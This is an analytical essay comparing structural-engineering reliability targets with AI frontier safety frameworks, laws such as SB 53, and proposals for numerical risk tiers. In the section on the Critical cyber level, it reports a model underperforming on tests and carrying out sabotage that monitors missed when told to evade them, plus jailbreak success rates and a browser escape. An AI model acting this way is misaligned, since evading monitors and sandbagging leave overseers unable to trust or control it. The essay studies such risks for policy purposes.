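California's SB 53 defines a tier by harm, as structural codes do. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues.

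These figures are only lower limits, so an attack that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone fall into the same class. The JCSS table, by contrast, does not cover extreme losses. With the invented values used earlier (k of $100 million and r of 1), the cost-optimal annual probability is 1 in 10 for a loss of $1 billion and 1 in 100,000 for a million deaths. No single accepted probability could suit both, so legislators would have to divide the class before setting accepted probabilities.

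SB 53 sets no numerical reliability target. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If k, the cost of dividing the failure probability by e, is $100 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 1% of k.

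The legal thresholds are also far below OpenAI's. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the legal thresholds are one fortieth of its casualty figure and one two-hundredth of its damage figure. One casualty would then be equivalent to $100 million of damage in OpenAI's thresholds and $20 million in the laws. Both amounts are above the usual $10 million for a death, even though the casualties include serious injuries.

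OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It uses a harm figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and has three tiers each for cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyber and for weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so OpenAI lowered the harm figure by a factor of 40 or more without moving those thresholds. In the cost-optimal formula, dividing H by 40 would make the target 40 times laxer.

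The EU code covers four systemic risks, those three plus harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It lets each developer define its own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and its own criteria for accepting a risk. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for all of these except manipulation, which it does not yet estimate. It deploys a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" after a safety margin, but does not state what those levels are. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has also treated the model as having crossed it. This is a better response to ignorance than loosening the target, as the JCSS rule would.

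### What the tiers have in common

| Tier | What defines it | Harm | What follows | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, highest class | Use of the building | Collapse of a building such as a concert hall | A stronger design | 1 in 10 million a year |
| OpenAI, High | Ability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release | Not stated |
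| OpenAI, Critical | Ability | The same | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Ability, or added harm for cyber | Severe harm | Mitigations and a judgment of acceptability | Not stated |
| Anthropic, capability thresholds | Ability | Catastrophic harm | Safeguards, which Anthropic defends in its risk reports | Not stated |
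| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | A published framework for managing the risk | Not stated |
| EU code | Ability, as each developer defines it | Four kinds of systemic risk | A judgment of acceptability by the developer | Left to the developer |

A list of safeguards can be a reasonable substitute for a probability if there is a target to check the list against. Designers who follow the European building rules work from a list of requirements and seldom calculate a failure probability, but the code writers have a target to compare the rules with. Köhler and colleagues used that target to check how close typical designs come to it. Nobody can do the same for OpenAI's list or Anthropic's, because neither company has said what failure probability its safeguards should achieve. If a safeguard turns out to be weaker than expected,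 there is no target for judging whether the remaining protection is still enough.

### A model at the Critical cyber level

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest tier, Critical, for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

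As evidence for the rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer.

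The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, but OpenAI halted only part of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and testing met its new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused until they could. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The definition it applied to Astra in September has almost the same wording as the April 2025 version.

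OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and published some of the results behind this conclusion. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or about 1.6 cuts by a factor of e.

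These figures don't give a probability of catastrophe. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year and 85 of them (8.5%) get past the refusals. If 1 in 1,000 of the attempts that also get past every other safeguard causes severe harm, the yearly probability of severe harm depends on how many of the 85 the other safeguards stop.

| Share stopped by the other safeguards | Yearly probability of severe harm |
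|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 120 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 12,000 |

With k at $100 million and r at 1, the cost-optimal target for a loss of $200 billion is 1 in 2,000 a year, which falls inside this range. OpenAI's published results are compatible with a risk well above or well below that target. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, which should reduce the number of attempts, but it did not say by how much.

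OpenAI did publish one figure that resembles a safety cost. Its new monitoring system takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it watches. A cost-optimal calculation would also need to know how much this monitoring lowers the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 internal tasks. But Astra also reveals less in the written reasoning that the monitors read. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that they missed.

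This weakness matters for OpenAI's newest proposal for shared capability thresholds, dated 30 November. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, and that developers would first have to show they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Perplexity is an even weaker indicator than a cyber test of the harm a model could do, so these thresholds would be further from consequence classes than the current ones. However, a regulator could turn the monitoring requirement into a pass mark, such as the share of deliberate evasions that monitors must catch.

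### Independent ratings of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. They argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that limit or notice when it weakens.

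They also found that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% for governance, where companies can copy other industries, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their oversight a great deal by imitating one another, but none of them is much of a model for setting an accepted level of risk.

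The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They record whether companies have made written commitments, not whether those commitments are good or whether companies follow them, and they rely on subjective judgment. The criteria come from a risk-management framework that co-author Siméon Campos proposed earlier that year, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's view of good practice. The ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. These limits have little effect on the finding about accepted risk, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

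Simpler counts of these policies are more favourable. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Many companies have therefore written down when they would stop, but the conditions depend on abilities and safeguards that the companies judge themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's framework, that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

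### Why companies avoid numbers

The best reason for not publishing numbers is that the risks are hard to measure. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can test for the abilities behind it, and it can test whether a model finds software flaws much more easily than it can estimate how many attackers will use those flaws. It treats the ability tests as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model, so its decisions rest on what it calls "holistic judgment". This difficulty is a good reason not to publish a precise forecast but a weaker reason not to publish a limit, because building codes already set limits on notional probabilities. A company could likewise set a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on a probability calculated by a stated method, and outsiders could then argue about the method.

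Anthropic objects to rigid commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A fixed probability could do the same if staff spent their time defending a calculation instead of finding new problems. This is a serious risk for any target that nobody can verify. But it is a better reason to revise a number often than to have none, because a company that relaxes a published limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has to explain why.

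Amodei objects to thinking about AI as a gamble with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers' actions can change the risk. The cost-optimal method is consistent with his view, since it treats the probability as something that spending can change. His objection is a good reason not to treat an expert's estimate of extinction risk as a fact about the future, but it gives a developer no reason to keep its own risk limit private.

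Companies probably also have unstated legal and commercial reasons not to publish an accepted probability of catastrophe. Under SB 53, it would be much harder to prove that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk than to prove that the risk exceeded 1 in 2,000. If a company published that it accepted a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of thousands of deaths, plaintiffs would also cite that after an accident. This problem doesn't arise with building codes, because the builders who follow them don't choose β. For the same reason, a regulator could publish an accepted probability for AI more easily than a developer could.

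## Proposals for numerical risk tiers in AI

A company that published the probability of catastrophe it accepts would invite lawsuits, but researchers can propose such figures without that risk. Most of their proposals would limit expected harm, which is H·P in the cost-optimal formula. At the optimum, H·P equals k·r regardless of the size of the loss, so a limit on expected harm is close to what the cost-optimal method recommends, as long as the limit is based on the cost of safety.

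### Limits on risk instead of ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, an AI system must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in other industries have set specific numbers for such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

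A developer could estimate the risk of each new model and withhold any model whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide releases this way. For now, a model that exceeds a risk threshold might trigger further tests or a report to the board or a regulator. They would mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would choose an acceptable risk, trace how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without certain safeguards. Developers would then test for that capability, which is easier than estimating the risk.

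Code writers use β in much the same way, to check the rules that designers follow, but an AI model's abilities are much more weakly linked to harm than a design rule is to β. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was.

One argument for risk thresholds is that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let regulators set the same limit for different risks and so allocate safety resources consistently. The cost-optimal formula supports using a common unit, but it gives different limits for risks that cost different amounts to reduce. Suppose k is $100 million for cyber risk and $10 million for biological risk, with r at 1. The optimal expected harm is then $100 million a year for cyber risk and $10 million a year for biological risk. A common limit of $100 million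 a year would give a developer no reason to cut expected biological harm from $100 million to $10 million, although the cut would cost $23 million and prevent $90 million of harm a year. This is why the JCSS table has separate rows for three levels of safety cost.

Koessler and colleagues also expect that setting a limit in advance will stop companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. They admit that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates instead. Their remedies include using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps of a scenario so that nobody can steer the total. These would help against deliberate bias but not against a mistake that all the assessors share.

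### How much risk to accept

Most regulators have chosen acceptable risks by copying other industries. Others have looked at the risks people already take, such as driving, or used cost-benefit analysis. Copying gives little guidance on large accidents, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Differences in benefits and safety costs might explain part of that 100,000-fold range, but probably not all of it. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis because its benefits have no close parallel.

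In their framework, larger benefits and higher safety costs both justify a looser threshold. Higher safety costs do too in the cost-optimal formula, but a model's total benefits matter only to whether the developer should release it. The only benefits that affect how much to spend on safeguards are those the safeguards destroy, such as medical research that a filter blocks.

A single threshold can't work well for both decisions. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement that separates the decisions better by using two thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable regardless of cost. Between the thresholds, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

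Benefits are hard to measure even with a good rule for weighing them against risk. Maritime regulators took the ratio of risk to benefit that society accepts in aviation and applied it to ships, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances.

### The Oxford proposal

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a standard for risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines the tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be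 unacceptable. If these tiers follow expected harm, the serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. The figures are only illustrations, but any such table implies how bad one harm is relative to another, even if it includes no monetary values.

Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical tiers only where the error bars are tolerable. They think the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. For such harms they recommend tiers based on scenarios, where the top tier is the full scenario and lower tiers are parts of it. For example, an AI agent that escapes its test environment might belong to a lower tier, and one that nobody can shut down to the top tier. Scenario tiers rank harms by severity, as consequence classes do, but they don't set a target probability.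 They can also warn too late if the scenario unfolds quickly.

They also recommend safety buffers that are larger for higher tiers and larger measurement errors. A developer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 might have to show a risk of 1 in a million to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Unlike the JCSS rule for uncertain loads, this gives developers a reason to measure risk more accurately.

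Developers could choose their own safeguards under what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, as long as the model ends up in an acceptable tier. In their invented example, a new method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests cuts the risk by 10% and costs $500,000. If each further 10% cut cost the same, k would be about $4.7 million. Regulators could collect such figures for real safeguards, which are the most obvious missing input for calculating a cost optimum. The budget alone would not produce the optimum, because a developer whose model is just inside an acceptable tier has no reason to buy another safeguard, even one that costs $5 million and prevents $50 million of harm. Caputo and colleagues think it may be better for regulators to require particular safeguards instead, whatever they cost, while the science of safeguards is young.

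Caputo and colleagues accept that society loses something when a company withholds a safe model, but they would concentrate on harm until benefits can be measured better. Nobody can say how much a particular model will raise productivity or speed up a cure for cancer, or how to weigh economic growth against deaths from terrorism. Their approach is reasonable for a first set of tiers, but a regulator that ignored the benefits lost to safeguards would underestimate k and set the limits too strictly.

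Experts were less sure about numerical thresholds than these proposals suggest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The proposal that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least use numerical ranges, drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32.2%. On a scale from −2 to 2, agreement with having a single threshold for unacceptable risk averaged −0.67, which fits the practice in structural engineering of setting a different target for each class. Letting companies alone set thresholds averaged −1.43. Private-sector respondents were neutral on average about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70).

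### A dollar figure for cyber misuse

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the step that Koessler and colleagues recommend, from a model's abilities to expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add up the attacks that AI makes possible and multiply the total by the exposure factor for how the developer releases the model.

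Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with losses scaled up to the world from surveys of British businesses and American individuals. The FBI's count of reported losses in 2024, $16.6 billion, is a lower bound. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, three of which appear below. The added harm is what would result if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

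| Attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Their chance of success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware at large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |
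| All ten kinds | | | | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The exposure factor then gives the added harm under other release conditions.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
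| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access ($1 billion / $67.9 billion). Vetting is least effective against the most skilled attackers. Its exposure factor is 0.001 for unskilled attackers, who rarely pass an identity check, but 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as ordinary customers.

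SB 53 applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues use it as a reference for a whole year's expected harm, mostly from frauds far too small for the law to cover. The figure is also not a cost optimum. With k at $100 million and r at 1, the optimum would allow $100 million of added harm a year, or 0.15% of public access. The $1 billion limit would be optimal if dividing the harm by e cost $1 billion, which is possible because restricting public access to a capable model also excludes many people who would use it to defend their systems.

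### Why the 1.5% is only illustrative

Anterola and colleagues call the result illustrative for several reasons. It scales with the estimate of total cybercrime, and that estimate's 90% interval alone moves the required exposure between 0.7% and 7%. They set the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so those figures are not independent evidence. The figure for infrastructure implies six successful attacks a year that cost $3 billion each, which seems too many, since attacks that large make headlines. The exposure factors are their own guesses. The result also leaves out the use of AI for defence. If defensive use cancelled three quarters of the added harm from low-skilled attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

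The chance that an attack on a large company succeeds is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues also estimated it by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's successive stages, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They do not resolve the difference.

Most of these doubts would not overturn the conclusion that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even if total cybercrime were $100 billion and defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from low-skilled attacks, the remaining added harm would be about $3.7 billion. This estimate assumes that AI increases the number of skilled attacks on companies by at least 10%, and the paper cites no evidence for that.

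The dollar estimate also plays almost no part in the capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed the simulated attack at all, within a fixed computing budget. By their estimates, a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the harm comes from phishing and fraud. A regulator that set the threshold by expected harm would have set it much lower. Anterola and colleagues instead defend their threshold on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

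The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that it doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the chosen interval, a single success is enough, since one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A minimum of 5% would work better. It would catch Mythos Preview, whose interval starts at about 26%, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and its interval starts at about 3%.

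### No number for biology, and a speed limit for AI research

Anterola and colleagues set no figure for biological attacks. For cyberattacks, they can check each part of the formula against crime records and test results, and correct it. In biology there are almost no attempts to count, nobody has observed a modern attack of the kind they model, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Developers also have no biological equivalent of the simulated network attack, meaning a test that covers a whole attack, resists saturation and has independent support. Many existing tests measure knowledge, and the best models already score near the top on these. Few measure hands-on laboratory work, which Anterola and colleagues think still stops most attackers.

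They do describe the trigger they would want if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the hardest stages of an attack, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would be met if the 90th-percentile estimate showed that the model had doubled the chance of a successful attack. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits should apply to absolute increases in risk, which is a good reason to doubt a trigger based on a relative increase. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion, doubling a yearly probability of 1 in 1 million adds $1 million of expected harm a year, while doubling 1 in 1,000 adds $1 billion. A regulator that doesn't know the baseline probability cannot tell how much expected harm the model has added.

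For AI that automates AI research, the paper bases its threshold on the speed of progress rather than on expected harm. Such automation would be unprecedented, and its danger would come from making other risks grow faster than defences against them. The proposed threshold, taken from OpenAI's definition, is a model that makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. Anthropic's definition is twice the usual progress for a year, which also adds twelve months' worth of progress. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the rate of improvement from the company's November 2025 model to Mythos Preview was 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4.

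The rule is easy to check, but it measures only speed. A year of progress at four times the trend would bring three extra years' worth of progress without ever crossing the threshold. The rule also measures progress made before the new model was available to help with research, and a jump in computing could trigger it without any automation. Neither the rule nor the capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 include a failure cost or failure probability, so neither can lead to a cost optimum.

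### What expected harm hides

Expected harm is $1 billion a year for each of a guaranteed yearly loss of $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion, and a 1 in 80 million yearly chance of losing $80 quadrillion, the earlier figure for the death of everyone. The cost-optimal formula treats all three alike. This is defensible if the loss figures include everything that matters, such as the fact that nobody rebuilds after extinction.

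However, the estimates are not equally reliable. Suppose, as earlier, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and that if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. The expected harm from the $1 trillion loss hardly changes, but the expected harm from human extinction rises from $1 billion to $81 billion a year.

Adding up expected harm can also hide the catastrophic part of a risk among ordinary losses. In the cyber estimate, attacks by the two most skilled groups of attackers make up only about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion total, on the assumption that a model like Mythos Preview gives them little help. These include the attacks on power grids and national systems that catastrophic tiers are meant to prevent. If AI made the extra attempts as successful as these groups' attacks already are, their share would rise to about $3.6 billion, but the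 total would rise by only 5%. OpenAI's Astra broke out of a well-defended browser, which suggests that the assumption is already out of date.

### Tiers that start from severity

A structural code avoids this by setting a probability for each consequence class, and an AI regulator could do the same. The table compares two ways of setting the probabilities. One keeps expected harm at $1 billion a year in every class, valuing each death at $10 million. The other starts from the same point but divides the accepted probability by 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch rule for nuclear plants takes the second form.

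| Deaths | Accepted yearly probability, equal expected harm | Accepted yearly probability, falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 640 trillion |

As the first row shows, a $1 billion limit would allow a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, which is far above anything that regulators accept elsewhere.

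The square rule gives the same answer as the cost-optimal formula, P* = k·r/H, if the failure cost grows with the square of the deaths. That assumption may be roughly right for part of the range. A disaster that kills 100,000 people could well do more than 100 times the damage of one that kills 1,000, because it overwhelms hospitals and stops trade. But the figure at the bottom of the last column, 1 in 640 trillion, is useless as a target because no safety argument is reliable enough to support it.

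Severity classes work for AI only if they apply to scenarios. A very capable general-purpose model could contribute to a mass-casualty event, so classifying whole models would put all such models in the top class. If each scenario has its own limit, the total risk allowed depends on the number of scenarios. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, where a single limit of 100 in a million replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. A regulator that split cyber risk into ten scenarios and kept the old limit for each would accept ten times the total risk.

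Wisakanto and colleagues offer a framework for classifying scenarios by severity and likelihood. They deliberately choose broad coverage over precision, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". The framework's tables give reference examples for several kinds of harm to society, so that different assessors rate the same scenario alike, and a report card combines the ratings. Decision-makers have to set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

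Broad bands are another reason to start from severity. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, and a scenario has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and a loss between $1 billion and $10 billion. Its expected harm is then between $1 million and $100 million a year, a factor of 100. If the loss determines the class, the regulator only has to compare the probability with the target, and the probability is uncertain by a factor of ten.

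### Where numbers can work now

| Harm | What people know about its size | What people know about its frequency | What a regulator could set now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cybercrime | Total within about a factor of ten | Surveys and police reports | A yearly limit on the harm that AI adds |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | A few large cases | Too few cases to extrapolate | A severity class and a calculated probability for named scenarios |
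| Biological attack | Hypothetical casualties | Almost nothing | A severity class and required safeguards |
| Loss of control | Anything up to extinction | Nothing | Scenario tiers |
| Automated AI research | No direct harm to measure | Speed of progress | A trigger for closer review |

Ordinary cybercrime meets the premises of the cost-optimal method best, because the losses are in money, victims recover, and police and insurers count the crimes. It also meets the condition that Caputo and colleagues stress most, that small harms should appear before large ones, because attackers break into weak systems before strong ones. But cybercrime is the least catastrophic item in the table, and a regulator could set the right limit on fraud and still know little about the risk of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals.

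For catastrophic cyberattacks, a regulator could cap the notional probability of a fixed scenario. Companies would have to calculate it the same way, because estimates for one step can be as far apart as 8.4% and 60%, and each company could otherwise choose its answer. In biology, experts' estimates could help compare two safeguards for the same model, because errors in the baseline largely cancel out. These estimates cannot yet show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

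The most useful numbers to collect first are those used to estimate the exposure factor. Developers could measure how often a false identity passes their checks, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often thieves take over customers' accounts, and outside auditors could repeat the measurements. These rates would replace the least supported guesses in the cyber estimate. Together with the cost of each safeguard, they would also give a first estimate of k. Much of the work would also apply to biology, where developers use many of the same checks to decide who gets access.

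## Limits and prohibitions in place of a cost optimum

A regulator that cannot calculate a trustworthy cost optimum for biological attacks or loss of control can still limit the risk. Engineers often do this when lives are at stake. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a purely economic treatment is often not sufficient for activities that put people at risk. Engineers and regulators use several other rules, which give very different answers for the same AI model.

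### Life-safety limits in structural design

Fischer and colleagues combine the JCSS targets with a minimum acceptable reliability, and a structure has to meet whichever is stricter. They derive the minimum from the marginal cost of saving lives, so the owner must keep adding strength as long as saving one more expected life costs less than society is willing to pay.

Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, leave deaths out of the failure cost because different ways of pricing them led to inconsistent targets. They set a separate limit on the risk to life instead. The target is the higher of the cost-optimal β and the minimum β that meets this limit.

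If a failure kills N people on average and society will pay V to save a life, the highest acceptable failure probability is

P = k·r/(N·V)

This limit is the cost-optimal formula with only deaths counted. It can't be stricter than an optimum that values each death at V and adds the other losses, so it matters only when the builder undervalues deaths or ignores them. In Rackwitz's example, with ten expected deaths valued at $3.3 million each, the limit is about 3 in a million a year. The owner who ignored deaths chose a probability about twenty times as high.

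The limit has little effect on the design of most structures. *Reliability and risk acceptance criteria for civil engineering structures* concludes that economics mostly determines the best design and that engineers need to check human safety only in special cases.

For a frontier model, the limit would mainly constrain the developer. With the values used earlier, the limit on the probability of an event that kills a million people is 1 in 100,000 a year, while a company able to lose at most $131 billion would choose 1 in 1,300. But the limit loosens as safety gets more expensive, so it does not guarantee anyone a fixed level of protection.

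### Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands does guarantee a fixed level. Under standards in force since 1 January 2017, according to the Dutch government's Delta Programme, nobody living behind the main dikes should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. The Dutch flood-protection network ENW gives the calculation:

individual risk = flood probability × share of those present who die × (1 − share evacuated)

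In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), a flood may kill one in ten of the people present. If nobody can leave in time, the yearly flood probability must be at most 1 in 10,000. In a larger deep polder, where one in a hundred would die, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If 90% of people can leave beforehand, both limits are ten times higher.

The government also calculates a cost optimum, valuing each death at €6.7 million and using a discount rate of 5.5%. The legal standard is based on the stricter of the two results, which is the individual limit for about a third of the 234 dike segments. The optimum is strict for a city, where a flood would destroy a lot of property, but it can be lax for a deep polder with few residents, where the individual limit applies instead.

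Officials then checked the risk of many deaths at once and took it into account in the standards for six dike segments in the southwest. They also assessed this risk for the whole country, since a limit on each segment does not limit the total. If every dike meets its standard, the chance of a flood that kills at least 10,000 people is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

The final standards are political decisions. The commission of the 1950s calculated an optimum of 1 in 125,000 a year for Central Holland but recommended 1 in 10,000. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission considered the calculation very uncertain, and it expected the dikes to have extra strength and a flood to do less than the maximum damage. ENW thinks the dikes built to the 1 in 10,000 standard may have had a flood probability near 1 in 100,000. The current limits for segments in the same area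 range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000.

A limit on each person's risk works much less well for AI. If an attack would kill a million people who could be anywhere in the world, each person's risk is only one eight-thousandth of the attack's probability, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would allow an 8% yearly chance of the attack. For extinction, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so the same limit would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Either way, the limit would permit 80,000 expected deaths a year.

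### Limits that fall as deaths rise

Dam regulators limit the risk of large accidents directly. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents, F, against the number of deaths, N, and prohibit the region where both are high. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Guiding the Nation's Future Investments in Coastal Risk Reduction*, the US Bureau of Reclamation pioneered this method and the Army Corps of Engineers later adopted a similar one. That report's example of a limit is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of more than 50 deaths.

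A regulator can extend this limit to larger accidents in the two ways used earlier for severity classes. It can tighten the limit in proportion to the number of deaths or, if it is especially averse to large accidents, in proportion to the square of that number.

| Deaths | Falling in proportion | Falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
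| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 400 billion |

The choice between the proportional and square rules also determines how much of the total risk comes from the largest accidents. Suppose an activity just meets the limit at every size from 50 deaths up to the death of everyone. Under the proportional rule, it causes about one expected death a year, half of it from accidents that kill more than a million people, and the total would be infinite if accidents had no maximum size. Under the square rule, it causes about 0.1 expected deaths a year, almost none of it from accidents that large. A regulator who fears a fat tail therefore has a reason to choose the square rule, even without an aversion to large accidents.

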